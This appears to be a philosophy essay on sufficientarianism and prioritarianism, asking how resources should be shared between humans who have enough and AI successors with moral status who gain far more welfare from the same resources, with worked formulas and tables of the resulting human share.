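# Whether humans are owed more than enough when AI successors gain far more from the same resources

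## Having enough beside minds that gain more

Philosophers who study distributive ethics, or how benefits and burdens should be shared, have long disagreed about sufficiency. Some hold that morality requires only that everyone have enough, while others hold that gains and gaps above that level also matter. The debate has been almost entirely about humans, who differ fairly little in how much they benefit from the same amount of food, medicine or money. Artificial minds could differ from humans far more. If AI systems came to have moral status, meaning that their interests mattered for their own sake, and if they drew much more welfare from the same resources, then humans who had enough would be competing for everything left over with AI systems that could benefit more from it.

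Suppose ten billion humans live beside a population of successors, AI minds with moral status that exist alongside humanity or come after it. Every human is exactly at the sufficiency threshold, T, the level at which a person has enough. There are enough resources to bring 100 trillion people to T, so the humans together hold 0.01 per cent of the total, leaving a vast surplus. The successors alive at the start also have enough by their own standard; otherwise, the demand that everyone have enough would require giving them part of the surplus. The efficiency ratio, k, is how many times more welfare a successor gains than a human from one more unit of resources. If k is 1,000, a unit that adds one point of welfare to a human life adds a thousand to a successor's.

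The case also assumes that nobody has earned the surplus or already owns it. Parfit (1995) makes the same assumption for his examples in *Equality or Priority?*, but acknowledges that the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought it begged the question. Nozick held that most goods already belong to someone and so are not up for distribution.

The human share is the fraction of all resources that goes to humans, which differs from the amount each human receives. Doubling every human's holding from T to 2T raises the human share from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent. If total resources grow tenfold while each human stays at T, the share drops to 0.001 per cent, but no human is worse off. If the human population doubles while its share stays fixed, each human falls to half of what they need. Arguments about what people are owed mostly concern the amount per person, so whether they support a particular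 share depends on the number of humans and the total resources.

### Enough, equal, or worse off first

In *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, Timmer (2021) summarises sufficientarianism as the view that justice requires that everyone has enough. Its defenders share a positive thesis that there are weighty reasons to secure enough for everyone, and that these reasons do not depend on any further good that would result. Some add a negative thesis that once everyone has enough, no principle of distribution such as equality or priority applies. Harry Frankfurt held both theses in 1987. In *Enough is too much*, Knight (2021) calls the combination the doctrine of sufficiency.

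Egalitarians, in the sense used here, believe it is bad or unjust in itself for some people to be worse off than others. Prioritarians believe a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is. The two views are easy to confuse because both favour helping the worse off. Parfit illustrates the difference with people at high altitude, who struggle to breathe and would struggle just as much if nobody lived lower down. Prioritarians likewise think a badly off person's claim depends on how that person fares in absolute terms, whether or not anyone else is better off.

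A small example shows how these views diverge even when nobody lacks anything essential. Following Knight, let 100 units count as enough, and let the units measure welfare. One human and one successor could end up in any of three outcomes:

| Outcome | Human | Successor | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 120 | 120 | 240 | 0 |
| Y | 110 | 400 | 510 | 290 |
| Z | 101 | 410 | 511 | 309 |

Both have enough in every row, so someone who accepts the negative thesis has no distributive ground for choosing among them. (Such a person may still care about other goals, as Knight notes, and a concern for the total would favour Z.) An egalitarian who looked only at the gap would rank X first, then Y, then Z. Hardly anyone looks only at the gap, though; most egalitarians also value benefits, and many would accept Y over X. A prioritarian needs some rule for how quickly benefits lose moral weight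 as people become better off. If the moral value of a life is the square root of its welfare, for example, X scores 21.9, Y scores 30.5 and Z scores 30.3, so the prioritarian would choose Y. A utilitarian, who counts only the total, would choose Z. Because nine units for someone at 101 outweigh ten for someone at 400, the prioritarian gives this human more than the utilitarian would, but much less than equality would require.

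That example depends on its units being welfare. Parfit insists that each unit in his own figures is an equal benefit whoever receives it, so the units cannot be equal quantities of resources. Among humans, extra resources usually do less for people who already have a lot, so utilitarians, egalitarians and prioritarians often support the same transfers from rich to poor. But Parfit points out that this is only an empirical regularity. Sometimes the better-off person would gain more, and then a utilitarian should favour giving the resources to that person. Successors with a high k are an extreme case of this. The choice between Y and Z trades nine units of human welfare against ten for the successor, as if k were about 1.1. With k at 1,000, the resources that would give the human those nine units would give the successor nine thousand.

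### From the utility monster to the super-beneficiary

Nozick described beings of this kind in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. His utility monster gains enormously more from others' sacrifices than they lose, so a theory that maximises total utility seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. Parfit replied in 1984 that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as the best human life. But he thought population size could produce similar results, since an extremely large population is conceptually possible.

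The monster's ability to gain is only part of what makes the case disturbing. Chappell's *Negative Utility Monsters* varies the story so that the monster begins in massive suffering, and suggests that intuitions may then reverse. The monster could be equally efficient in both versions, but it is worse off in the second, and a prioritarian would expect that to matter. For the same reason, k alone cannot settle what humans with enough are owed, because the answer also depends a good deal on how well off the successors already are.

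In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) replace the word "monster", which they consider potentially offensive, with "super-beneficiary", meaning a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. They distinguish it from a super-patient, whose interests would count for more because it has a higher moral status than humans. The standing case needs only super-beneficiaries whose moral status equals that of humans. They think the problem also arises for non-utilitarians. Someone who would never sacrifice one person for another may still think that public aid and unowned natural resources should go where the claims are strongest, and super-beneficiaries could have very strong claims. The compromise Shulman and Bostrom suggest would leave humans 0.01 per cent of resources.

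"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" lists nine routes by which digital minds could turn resources into well-being more efficiently than humans do. When humans have enough and AI successors would gain more from the same resources, it matters whether a route works on every theory of well-being or only on some, and whether it lets each mind gain more or only creates more minds.

Anyone with spare hardware can copy software quickly, so a handful of digital minds could multiply to outnumber humanity within a fraction of a human lifetime. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. (Shiller counts systems by observable traits such as stable goals and flexible intelligence, and leaves open whether they are conscious.)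 *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique written for Arb Research, argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate the size of a population with how efficiently it uses resources, and this objection seems right. A billion copies that each gain exactly what a human gains from a unit of resources have a k of 1, both individually and as a group, so although they have many claims, none is stronger than a human's.

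A successor's low resource needs are harder to classify. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy which keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds running for a year, or 120 times as much life for the same energy. This advantage would count on almost any theory of well-being, although the Arb Research critique finds little evidence offered for it beyond the falling price of hardware. It means that a successor needs few resources to reach a given standard of living, but k, as defined above, concerns the next unit of resources, and a successor already at that standard may not gain much from more. Low resource needs would probably create a large use for the surplus only if someone created additional minds.

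The same is true, more starkly, of preferences that take few resources to satisfy. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, engineers could build a mind that wants only for a particular red button to be pressed at least once. It would benefit from resources extremely efficiently until someone pressed the button, after which no further resources could benefit it. This way of gaining more from resources also depends on a preference-based theory of well-being, and some versions of that theory exclude such odd preferences.

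Subjective speed fits the standing case much better, because an individual who already exists keeps gaining as its resources grow. Digital minds might think thousands of times faster than humans, perhaps millions, and so live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom expect speed to increase almost in proportion to hardware at moderate speeds, with returns diminishing only near the limits of the technology. The argument requires only one assumption about well-being, that a longer experienced life contains more welfare.

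Hedonic range is the more speculative idea that engineered minds could feel pleasures beyond anything a human brain can produce. The evolutionary argument for it is that natural selection would favor pains more intense than pleasures, because an animal can lose all its future offspring in a few seconds in a fire, while no single meal or mating has so much at stake. Designers would not be under this pressure. A greater hedonic range would increase what each mind gains, but only so far as pleasure contributes to well-being, and the argument requires comparing intensities across very different minds. The Arb Research critique questions whether this comparison will give the result Shulman and Bostrom hope for, since on one way of making it every conscious mind has the same maximum.

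Their remaining routes are a better balance of pleasure over pain, stronger preferences, greater achievements or friendships, and minds of a more efficient size. Most of these also depend on what well-being is. Together, the nine routes make it fairly likely that some digital minds could get much more welfare from resources than humans do, if digital minds can have welfare at all. But k can still vary. It rises as humans grow richer if a successor's returns stay nearly linear while a human's diminish, and it falls if people invent expensive new ways of living much better.

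There is little expert opinion on super-beneficiaries. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people with backgrounds in digital minds research, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields in February and March 2025. In their survey form, *Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios* (2025), they told participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created in 2040 or earlier. They then asked what proportion of the collective welfare of all digital minds existing ten years after that would come from minds which "individually, have a welfare capacity greater than 1,000 humans". Forty-five people answered. The most common answer was zero and the mean was 23.1 per cent. The report gives the median as 7.5 per cent in its main text and 10 per cent in its appendix chart.

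Sceptics in the sample doubted that anyone could build such minds within ten years, or would have a commercial reason to, and some questioned whether "a thousand times human welfare" means anything. Others saw no biological ceiling on digital welfare, and argued that if super-beneficiaries existed, they might account for nearly all of it. Overall, participants leaned towards expecting many digital minds but few super-beneficiaries. Their median forecast was that digital minds' collective welfare capacity would match that of a billion humans within five years of the first such mind. These views are weak evidence about the standing case, which has no ten-year limit. The question also concerned capacity rather than efficiency, and a mind with a thousand times the human capacity that needs a thousand times the resources is no more efficient than a person. Caviola and Saad warn that their recruitment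 probably favoured people who already took digital minds seriously.

### Two objections to stopping at enough

If the negative thesis is true, humans in the standing case have no further distributive claim on the surplus, and concern for total welfare would favor giving all of it to the successors. There are two objections to this conclusion. The shift objection is that egalitarian or prioritarian reasons may change at the threshold but do not end there. The headroom objection is that people who have enough still have a morally weighty interest in room to improve. "Headroom" is a label for that interest, not an established term in philosophy.

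"Shift" does have an established use, but the term can mislead because Shields introduced it while defending sufficientarianism. In *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (2012), he proposed that the weight of reasons to benefit someone follows a different rule once that person has enough, and called this shift the view's "overlooked grain of truth". This proposal supports critics' objection to the negative thesis, since reasons that follow a different rule above the threshold are still reasons. Shields (2017) accepts this. He rejects the negative thesis and defends sufficiency principles on which distribution still matters after everyone has enough. A person can therefore raise the shift objection on behalf of humans in the standing case and remain a sufficientarian.

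## Whether reasons of justice stop at the threshold

The shift objection matters only if the negative thesis is plausible. Harry Frankfurt and Roger Crisp gave the best-known arguments for it, and both arguments are persuasive in cases involving only humans.

### Frankfurt and Crisp on having enough

Frankfurt was writing about money. He thought that people who complain about economic inequality usually have someone poor in mind, and that being poor is bad because it means having too little, whatever anyone else has. On his view, ending the poverty removes the complaint, even if the gap stays as wide. In 1987 he concluded that differences in wealth would have "no moral consequence" in a society where nobody had too little. In *On Inequality* (2015), he wrote more gently that such differences would be "of no special or deliberate concern".

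Enough, in this sense, is well above subsistence. A person has enough money when it is reasonable to be content with no more, which means roughly that anything still unsatisfying in their life is not due to a lack of money. *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016) points out that the level can vary with people's aims and circumstances. A successor with enormous projects might therefore need an enormous amount. This is one reason the standing case has to stipulate that the successors alive at the start already have enough by their own standard. Given that stipulation, Frankfurt would see nothing wrong with a successor holding a million times as much as a human at T.

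Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, reached a similar view by criticizing prioritarianism. Suppose that, on a welfare scale from 1 to 101, ten people are at 1 and 15,000 are at 98. A benefactor can either raise each of the ten to 51 or give each of the 15,000 a really good chocolate, which raises them to 99. Crisp lets the moral weight of each step up the scale fall steadily, from 100 for the lowest step to 1 for the highest. Helping the ten then scores 37,750, and giving the chocolates scores 45,000. Even with different weights, a large enough number of well-off people would still outweigh the ten. A prioritarian could respond by giving each additional beneficiary less weight when the beneficiaries are well off.

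Crisp uses his Beverly Hills case against that response. Ten Rich people are at level 80 and 10,000 Super-rich people are at 90, and someone can give fine wine to one group or the other, raising each person in it by two levels. If numbers count for little among the well off, the wine should go to the ten Rich, which Crisp finds absurd. He thinks concern for the worse off no longer applies to people this well off, and that among them "only utilities matter".

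The difference in group size supports this conclusion less than it seems to, because an ordinary prioritarian who adds up benefits in full would also serve the Super-rich, who are a thousand times as numerous. The negative thesis depends on Crisp's judgement about a variant in which the two groups are the same size and gain the same amount. He sees nothing to be said for serving the Rich first even then. That judgement may seem more plausible because the good is wine. Crisp tells readers who think wine trivial to substitute something that isn't, so suppose the good is ten more years of healthy life, worth the same to everyone who gets them. Many people would probably be at least slightly inclined to favour the Rich. Cholewa, in *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills*, examines how three more detailed specifications of the case affect the initial intuition, and proposes two thresholds instead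 of one. The case also threatens egalitarians, which is why Temkin (2003) replied to it in *Egalitarianism Defended*.

Besides the example, Crisp appeals to compassion to explain why priority should stop at a particular level. He describes an impartial spectator who imagines herself in everyone's position and feels more concern for people the worse off they are. Her compassion is a response to what people lack, so she stops feeling it for anyone whose life is good enough. She may still want a very well-off person with a headache to get a painkiller, but Crisp classes that as ordinary benevolence, which gives no one extra weight. The resulting principle gives absolute priority to non-trivial benefits for people below the threshold and no priority to anyone above it.

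Crisp considers a case close to the standing one, in which the spectator knows that the universe contains trillions of beings whose lives go far better than the best human life. He asks whether she would still think the people in Beverly Hills had enough. He admits that it is hard to know how to answer, but his intuition is that eighty good years on this planet would be enough for any being.

What humans are owed on Crisp's theory depends on that intuition. If the spectator's threshold stayed at eighty good years, humans at T would have no special claim on the surplus. If it rose to the level of the successors' lives, every human would be below it, and Crisp's principle would give humans absolute priority over any successor above it, however large k was. His own discussion of animals makes the lower threshold look less secure. He takes seriously the idea that a perfectly contented dog deserves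 compassion because a dog's life has so little in it. A spectator familiar with successors might regard a contented human in much the same way. The threshold is meant to apply to any being, so it is at least a little suspicious that it matches a good human lifespan.

Crisp also suspects that equality seems to matter among people who have enough because the idea grew out of envy, which sympathy then extended to cases where the person judging has nothing to gain. But Vandamme (2017), in *Why not More Equality?*, accepts the objection that a judgement with a bad origin may still be correct. He also raises a suspicion about the other side, since comfortable people have an interest in believing that others are owed no more than enough. Humans have the opposite interest when resources are divided between them and their successors, so those who argue for a larger human share should expect the same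 suspicion.

### Taxing the merely content

Paula Casal's 2007 article *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* separated the negative thesis from the positive thesis and made the standard objection to the negative one. In her example, a government has to raise money in a society where some people are merely content and others are super-contented. It could tax both groups alike, or even take more from the merely content, without pushing anyone below the threshold. Casal thinks people who accept the negative thesis should have a distributive objection to these policies, but they have none. Frankfurt may have shown that contented people need not be unhappy with what they have, but that would not make the distribution of everything else unimportant.

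In *Why sufficientarianism is not indifferent to progressive taxation* (2015), Kanschik disputes the application to tax. According to Farrelly's summary in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (2007), Casal concludes more broadly that principles of sufficiency can supplement equality and priority but cannot replace them.

Defenders of the negative thesis can respond by moving the threshold, but this leads to a dilemma, which Nielsen (2017), himself a defender, sets out in *Shielding Sufficientarianism from the Shift*. If enough means only that a person's basic needs are met, indifference to what happens above the threshold is very hard to accept, because the difference between the super-rich and people who barely get by is plainly relevant to justice. If enough means full contentment, indifference is easier to accept, but then a rich person's mild discontent counts as a deficiency alongside hunger.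 Hardly anyone in an ordinary society would reach a threshold that high, so the question of what happens above it would also rarely arise.

In the standing case, a high threshold need not be idle. If reaching T took a thousand times as many resources, humans at T would use 10 per cent of all resources instead of 0.01 per cent, leaving 90 per cent over. Raising the threshold is therefore the simplest way to give humans more, and it works without reasons of justice above the threshold. But it needs an argument that people below the new level really lack something, and once everyone has reached that level, the same dispute arises over the remaining surplus.

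### Indifference and the largest total

So far "the negative thesis" has covered two positions on the surplus. On the indifferent version, all distributions in which everyone has enough are equally just. On the aggregative version, nobody above the threshold gets priority, but larger benefits are better than smaller ones, so the best distribution is the one with the largest total.

Nielsen defends the indifferent version with an example, adapted from Shields, that makes it look as bad as possible. Suppose the threshold is 5. In one society, six people are all at 5. In another, one person is at 5 and the other five are at 1,000. Nielsen accepts that sufficiency gives no reason to prefer the second society, even though five people are far better off in it and nobody is worse off. Applied to the standing case, his view implies that giving the whole surplus to successors, giving it all to humans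 and destroying it are equally just. Neither humans nor successors have a claim on the surplus, so something other than distributive justice, such as a promise, a vote or benevolence, has to decide what happens to it.

Nielsen defends this view by arguing that the example relies on an "illusion of numbers". If a person at 5 has a steady income, decent housing, good health, an autonomous life and good prospects for their children, a person at 1,000 would need the welfare that comes from having all those things two hundred times over, and he thinks this is meaningless. Someone could have two hundred times as much money, but money is rarely what egalitarians and prioritarians ultimately care about. Nielsen proposes that above some absolute level of well-being, further resources do not benefit people in any way relevant to justice.

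Among humans this is a fair challenge, and large numbers in philosophical examples are often larger than a reader can picture. Super-beneficiaries are different, because we can at least suggest what the large number would stand for. A successor that lived thousands of good subjective years in one calendar year would have something a human lacks, many times over. Some of the experts Caviola and Saad surveyed doubted that "a thousand times human welfare" means anything. But if they are right, k cannot be 1,000 and the standing case cannot arise. Nielsen's defence is therefore weakest where successors do gain far more.

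Shields (2017) answers more generally in *Reply to Critics* that the big numbers only exaggerate a point that could be made with smaller ones, and that if numbers cannot represent advantage at all, it is unclear how anyone could be better or worse off than anyone else. He adds that the negative thesis implies that huge inequalities above the threshold would not matter even if they were possible, and denying that they are possible does not show that they would not matter. He compares this defence to that of a utilitarian who answers objections about slavery by denying that slavery would ever maximise utility.

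Crisp leans towards the aggregative version. He calls utilitarianism above the threshold a plausible view, though he adds that nothing in his account of compassion requires it. Benbaji (2006), in *Sufficiency or Priority?*, describes a related position, weak sufficientarianism, on which priority to the worse off gradually falls to zero as people approach the threshold. On this view, benefits both above and below the threshold matter more the larger they are and the more people receive them.

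On this version the whole surplus goes to the successors, because each unit of it does k times as much good for them and no priority offsets the difference. At a k of 1,000, giving a unit to a human loses 99.9 per cent of the welfare it could have produced. Even if k were only 1.01 for every unit in the surplus, the human share would still be 0.01 per cent, because maximising a total does not divide resources in proportion to how much each side gains. Humans would receive some of the surplus only if the successors' returns fell so far that their last unit did less good than a human's first unit beyond T.

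Casal's objection therefore helps humans less than it may seem to. Many people would reject the indifferent version because they would be appalled at destroying the surplus, but they could then accept the aggregative version, which rules out the waste and leaves humans no better off. To justify giving humans more, an objector has to show that it matters who receives the benefits as well as how large they are.

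### The shift that replaces indifference

Shields wants to keep the threshold without being indifferent to what people have above it. He distinguishes two ways in which our reasons might change when someone has enough. The diminution thesis holds that our reasons to benefit people are weaker once they have enough. Most people would agree, but so would any prioritarian, who thinks these reasons are weaker above any level than below it. So someone can accept the diminution thesis without thinking that the threshold has any special significance.

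That is why Shields relies on the shift thesis, which places "a discontinuity in the rate of change of the marginal weight" of reasons to benefit someone at the point where that person has enough. Suppose we plot how much it matters to give a person one more unit against how well off that person already is. An ordinary prioritarian draws a smooth curve that slopes down to the right, while Shields's curve has a corner at the threshold. The weight might fall steeply until the person has enough and much more gently after that. Anyone who draws such a corner is treating the threshold as morally special.

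The shift thesis rules out only applying the same distributive rule above the threshold as below it. It leaves open how the weight of reasons of justice changes above the threshold. If the weight drops to zero at the threshold and stays there, the result is the negative thesis, which Shields counts as one kind of shift, though not the kind he defends.

Nielsen mainly objects that Shields never gives a satisfactory reason to believe in the shift. Wanting one because it softens an unpopular implication does not show that anything changes at the threshold. Nielsen also thinks the graph is misleading. A single bent line suggests one reason whose strength changes at the threshold, but Shields seems to have two separate reasons in mind: a strong one to bring people up to the threshold, and a weaker one, such as fairness, that applies above it. If so, Shields has to say how to weigh them when they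 conflict. If fairness to someone above the threshold can outweigh bringing another person up to it, having enough is just one consideration among many, and Nielsen finds it odd to call this a theory of sufficiency. If fairness can never outweigh it, Shields is committed to the lexical priority he wanted to avoid.

Shields allows other reasons to outweigh sufficiency, because he denies that even a tiny disadvantage matters more than every other possible benefit. He suggests two ways the shift could arise. First, some reasons are satiable, so when a person has enough to satisfy one completely, it no longer applies and only the others remain. Second, the shift could occur without satiable reasons. Suppose one reason gives a constant weight of 5 to each further unit of some good, and another starts out heavier but weakens as a person gets more. The weakening reason is decisive until its weight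 falls below 5, after which the constant reason is. Shields applies this to parents, who he thinks may keep raising a child even if someone else would do it better, provided the child's loss doesn't outweigh the parents' own interest in parenting.

This second method works when the two reasons conflict, as the parent's and the child's interests do. If the reasons supported the same benefit and their weights added together, the point where they crossed would not mark a threshold, because a smoothly falling weight plus a constant also falls smoothly. The method applies to a human and a successor who need the same unit of resources, since their interests conflict. But the more the successor would gain from the unit, the heavier the reason on its side, and the earlier that reason overtakes the human's. A threshold located this way would therefore sink as k rose, possibly to a level at which no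 human had a decent life. Satiable reasons would better suit anyone who wants T to stay fixed whatever successors can do with resources.

### Silence about the surplus

Even if there is a shift, something has to determine what happens after it. Vandamme separates two attitudes to inequality among people who have enough. Someone who is indifferent judges that these inequalities are not unjust, while someone who is agnostic makes no judgment, either because they do not know or because they decline to say. Frankfurt is indifferent and Shields, on Vandamme's reading, is agnostic. Shields's theory is therefore partial and needs a second principle for the surplus, which could be egalitarian, prioritarian or utilitarian, or could require making the worst-off person as well off as possible.

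Vandamme is fairly sympathetic to this silence and suggests practical reasons for it. Poverty is urgent, fellow citizens are more likely to agree to end it than to equalise incomes, and demanding that everyone have enough gives clear guidance. A philosopher might also assume, mistakenly in Vandamme's view, that getting everyone to the threshold will take centuries and that the world will never have to decide what comes next.

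Shields accepts that his view is partial and says he has been "silent, if not agnostic" about which principle applies to the surplus, though he believes that some principle does. He rejects the practical explanation, arguing that feasibility is too contingent to support a principle of justice, since the most feasible option is often to leave things as they are. He thinks the charge of indifference will always count against the negative thesis, and he prefers an incomplete theory to an implausible one.

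That seems reasonable as a way of defining sufficientarianism, but it leaves the whole question open in the standing case. Everyone has enough on the first day, with 99.99 per cent of resources left over, so the urgent task is complete and there is no practical reason to put off the question. Whoever divides the surplus has to use some principle, and that choice decides whether humans get any of it. If the second principle is utilitarian, a follower of Shields will give the surplus to the AI successors as readily as a follower of Crisp.

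### Burdens on people who have enough

The clearest evidence that some distributive reason survives above the threshold concerns how burdens are shared. In *What is Wrong with Sufficiency?*, Nielsen (2019) divides the usual complaint about ignoring inequality into one about sharing benefits and one about sharing burdens. He finds that sufficiency views with several thresholds answer the complaint about benefits better if the thresholds concern different goods than if they all concern the same one. But he concludes that no existing sufficiency view has a plausible answer about burdens, and he regards this as a threat to every version of sufficientarianism.

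A case involving a successor shows why. Take 100 units of welfare as enough, as in the earlier example, and suppose a human is at 120 and a successor at 400. They share some infrastructure that needs repair, and either could pay. Because k is 1,000, a payment that would lower the human's welfare by 0.02 units would lower the successor's by 20. On the indifferent version, it is not unjust to make the human pay. On the aggregative version, the human ought to pay this bill and each one after it, until after a thousand such bills the human is down to 100 and the successor is still at 400. The positive thesis then protects the human from falling any further, but the human has lost everything above the threshold. The aggregative version would even favour transferring the human's extra holdings to the successor straight away, without waiting for repairs to be needed.

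I suspect most people would think the successor should bear at least some of these costs, even knowing that the human will have enough either way. Someone who accepts the shift thesis can agree, but only by adding a principle for people above the threshold, such as equality or priority. The added principle then explains why the successor should bear them, and the idea of having enough plays no part.

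If that reaction to the bills is sound, the shift objection shows that at least one distributive reason applies to people who have enough, and both versions of the negative thesis are false. The objection does not show how strong that reason is. A unit of welfare for a human could count for slightly more than a unit for a successor, and the human's claim would still be outweighed whenever the successor would gain a thousand times as much. A person who thinks the successor should pay when both would lose the same amount of welfare may hesitate when the successor would lose a thousand times more.

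The objection also does not establish that the reason favours humans. Concern for the worse off benefits whoever is worse off. In the standing case, the successors alive at the start have enough by their own standard, but their lives need not be better than a human's. A successor could have modest needs, meet all of them and still be worse off than a human at T. It would then have the stronger claim on grounds of priority, as well as gaining more from every unit.

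## How priority to the worse off trades against efficiency

In the repair example, a human at 120 and a successor at 400 share a bill. Paying it would lower the human's welfare by 0.02 units or the successor's by 20. Someone can believe that a human's losses matter more, unit for unit, and still think the human should pay, because the idea of priority doesn't specify how much more they matter. Adler and Norheim (2022), in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, describe a family of views that ranges from almost no extra weight for the worse off to almost absolute priority for them. *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off* assumes that neither end of this range is plausible, but that still leaves nearly all of the range open.

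### Who gets the next unit

Assume for now that both populations are fixed, even though successors might be able to multiply, and that one more unit of resources can go to either a human or a successor. A prioritarian multiplies what each would gain by a priority weight, which is the moral value of one more unit of welfare for someone at their level of welfare. If the successor would gain k times as much as the human, the human should get the resources only if the human's weight is more than k times the successor's. For example, if the successor would gain 1,000 times as much but the human's weight is only 50 times the successor's, giving the resources to the successor produces 20 times as much moral value.

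To apply the test, we need to know how quickly the weight falls as people become better off. The most common formula gives a life at welfare level w a moral value of w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or log w when γ equals 1, where γ is the strength of priority. At γ = 0 the formula is utilitarian, and at γ = 1/2 it is the square-root rule from the earlier example of outcomes X, Y and Z, apart from a constant factor. *Prioritarianism and Climate Change* (Adler and Treich 2015) shows that if one person is K times better off than another, a small benefit to the worse-off person matters K^γ times as much as the same benefit to the better-off one.

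So the human gets the next unit if K^γ is greater than k. Suppose the successor is already 1,000 times better off, so K is 1,000, and k is also 1,000. At γ = 1/2, the human's welfare counts about 32 times as much as the successor's, so the successor gets the unit. At γ = 1, it counts 1,000 times as much and the claims tie. At γ = 2, it counts a million times as much and the human gets the unit.

The successor in the repair example is only three and a third times as well off as the human. If paying the bill would reduce either one's welfare by the same amount, the successor should pay for any γ above zero. But the successor would lose 1,000 times as much welfare as the human, so it should pay only if γ is above about 5.7. Anyone who thinks the successor should pay either gives the worse off very strong priority or has some other reason.

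### Dividing everything

The same test can settle how to divide all resources. Assume that a human with r units of resources has welfare r, and that a successor with r units has welfare k times r. This is a simplification, but it roughly fits a successor that spends its resources on running faster, as long as it stays well below the limits of the technology. Assume also that the same formula applies to every individual. (Applying it to humans and successors as two groups would be a different view, with different results.)

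In the best division, the next unit of resources must do equal moral good wherever it goes, since otherwise moving some resources would improve things. For a human with h units, the next unit adds 1 to welfare, at a weight of h^(−γ). For a successor with s units, the next unit adds k to welfare, but the successor's welfare is already ks, so the weight is (ks)^(−γ). Setting the two equal gives

h^(−γ) = k × (ks)^(−γ)

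and rearranging gives the ratio of what each successor has to what each human has:

s/h = k^((1−γ)/γ)

Adler and Treich reach an equivalent result for a different problem. They imagine a planner who can let the present generation consume some output or invest it so that it grows for a later generation. The growth factor corresponds to k, because resources do more good when passed on to people who will be better off anyway. Without diminishing returns, their solution is the formula above. They find that as γ rises, the planner moves towards equal consumption in the two periods.

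If there are n successors for each human, the human share is 1/(1 + n × s/h). The table shows the results when k is 1,000 and there are 1,000 successors per human. (The figure of 1,000 is only a round number. Caviola and Saad used it as a cut-off for welfare capacity in their survey, but nobody has measured k.)

| Strength of priority (γ) | Resources per successor, relative to a human | Welfare per successor, relative to a human | Human share |
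|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | 0.0001% |
| 3/4 | 10 times | 10,000 times | 0.01% |
| 1 | equal | 1,000 times | 0.1% |
| 2 | about 1/32 | about 32 times | 3% |
| Absolute priority | 1/1,000 | equal | 50% |

The human share varies by a factor of half a million across the rows, although every row gives priority to the worse off and uses the same facts about humans and successors. Humans are worse off than successors in every row except the last.

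At γ = 1, k drops out of the formula and everyone gets the same amount of resources. A higher k strengthens a successor's claim to the next unit because the successor gains more from it, but also weakens that claim because the successor is already better off. On weaker versions of prioritarianism, where γ is below 1, the larger gain matters more, so humans get less as k rises. When γ is above 1, the successor's lower weight matters more, so humans get a larger share as k rises. If k rose to a million with still 1,000 successors per human, the human share at γ = 1/2 would drop from about one part in a million to one part in a billion, while the share at γ = 2 would rise from 3 per cent to 50 per cent.

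The bottom row shows the limit as γ goes to infinity, a rule economists call leximin. It ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person, breaks ties by the welfare of the second worst off, and so on. Here it equalises welfare, and humans get exactly half the resources only because k and n are set to the same number. With k at a million and 1,000 successors per human, leximin would give humans 99.9 per cent, since the successors could match human welfare with the remaining 0.1 per cent. It would put a tiny benefit to a human who was even slightly worse off before enormous benefits to any number of successors. This is the usual reason for rejecting absolute priority to the worse off, and humans who want a large share should be wary of resting their case on such priority.

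### Shares, amounts and the threshold

Even a tiny share can make each human rich, because what one human receives depends on total resources as well as on the human share. The simplest way to measure the total is as a multiple of the resources needed to bring every human to T. In the standing case, that multiple is 10,000. The next table shows the amount per human at that multiple and at a multiple of a billion, and then in a world where k and the number of successors per human are both a million.

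| γ | k and n both 1,000; total 10,000 | k and n both 1,000; total a billion | k and n both a million; total a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.01 T | 1,000 T | 0.001 T |
| 1 | 10 T | 1 million T | 1,000 T |
| 2 | about 300 T | about 31 million T | 1 million T |
| Absolute priority | 5,000 T | 500 million T | 500 million T |

Even weak priority, at γ = 1/2, gives each human about 1,000 times T when resources are a billion times what human sufficiency requires. Humans then hold only a millionth of the world's resources, but relative to their needs they are richer than almost anyone alive today. If k and n rise to a million each, the same γ gives each human only a thousandth of T, even though total resources are unchanged. The successors are then too numerous and too efficient for weak priority to hold much back from them.

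At that point only the guaranteed minimum keeps humans at T. *Thresholds in Distributive Justice* (Timmer 2021) explains that a theory can apply one principle to people below a threshold and another to people above it, with a rule for conflicts that either gives one principle lexical priority or weighs the two against each other. If securing T for everyone has lexical priority and the formula applies only to what remains, each human gets T or the amount in the table, whichever is more. Where the table shows a fraction of T, humans get exactly T and priority to the worse off adds nothing. In those cases, a prioritarian and someone who accepts the aggregative version of the negative thesis would divide the surplus in the same way, even though the prioritarian believes that reasons of priority continue above the threshold.

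Priority adds something to the guarantee only if total resources, as a multiple of what human sufficiency requires, exceed 1 + n × k^((1−γ)/γ). In the standing case, with k at 1,000 and 1,000 successors per human, this happens only if γ is above about 3/4. At 3/4, humans get 0.01 per cent of the resources, which is also the share Shulman and Bostrom proposed as a compromise. Their proposal assumed wealth many orders of magnitude beyond today's. If resources are a billion times what sufficiency requires, 0.01 per cent is 100,000 T for each human, but in the standing case it is only T.

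Under the power formula, the human share stays the same however abundant resources are. If total resources double, every human and every successor gets twice as much. One could reasonably think that the strength of priority should depend on how much there is. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) develops two opposite rules for this. Under one, a society gives increasing priority to the worst off as total welfare rises. In the paper's ventilator example, the most vulnerable patients get the ventilators once the supply is large enough relative to the vulnerable share of the population. Under the other, a society gives more weight to the worst off in a crisis and more weight to efficiency in good times.

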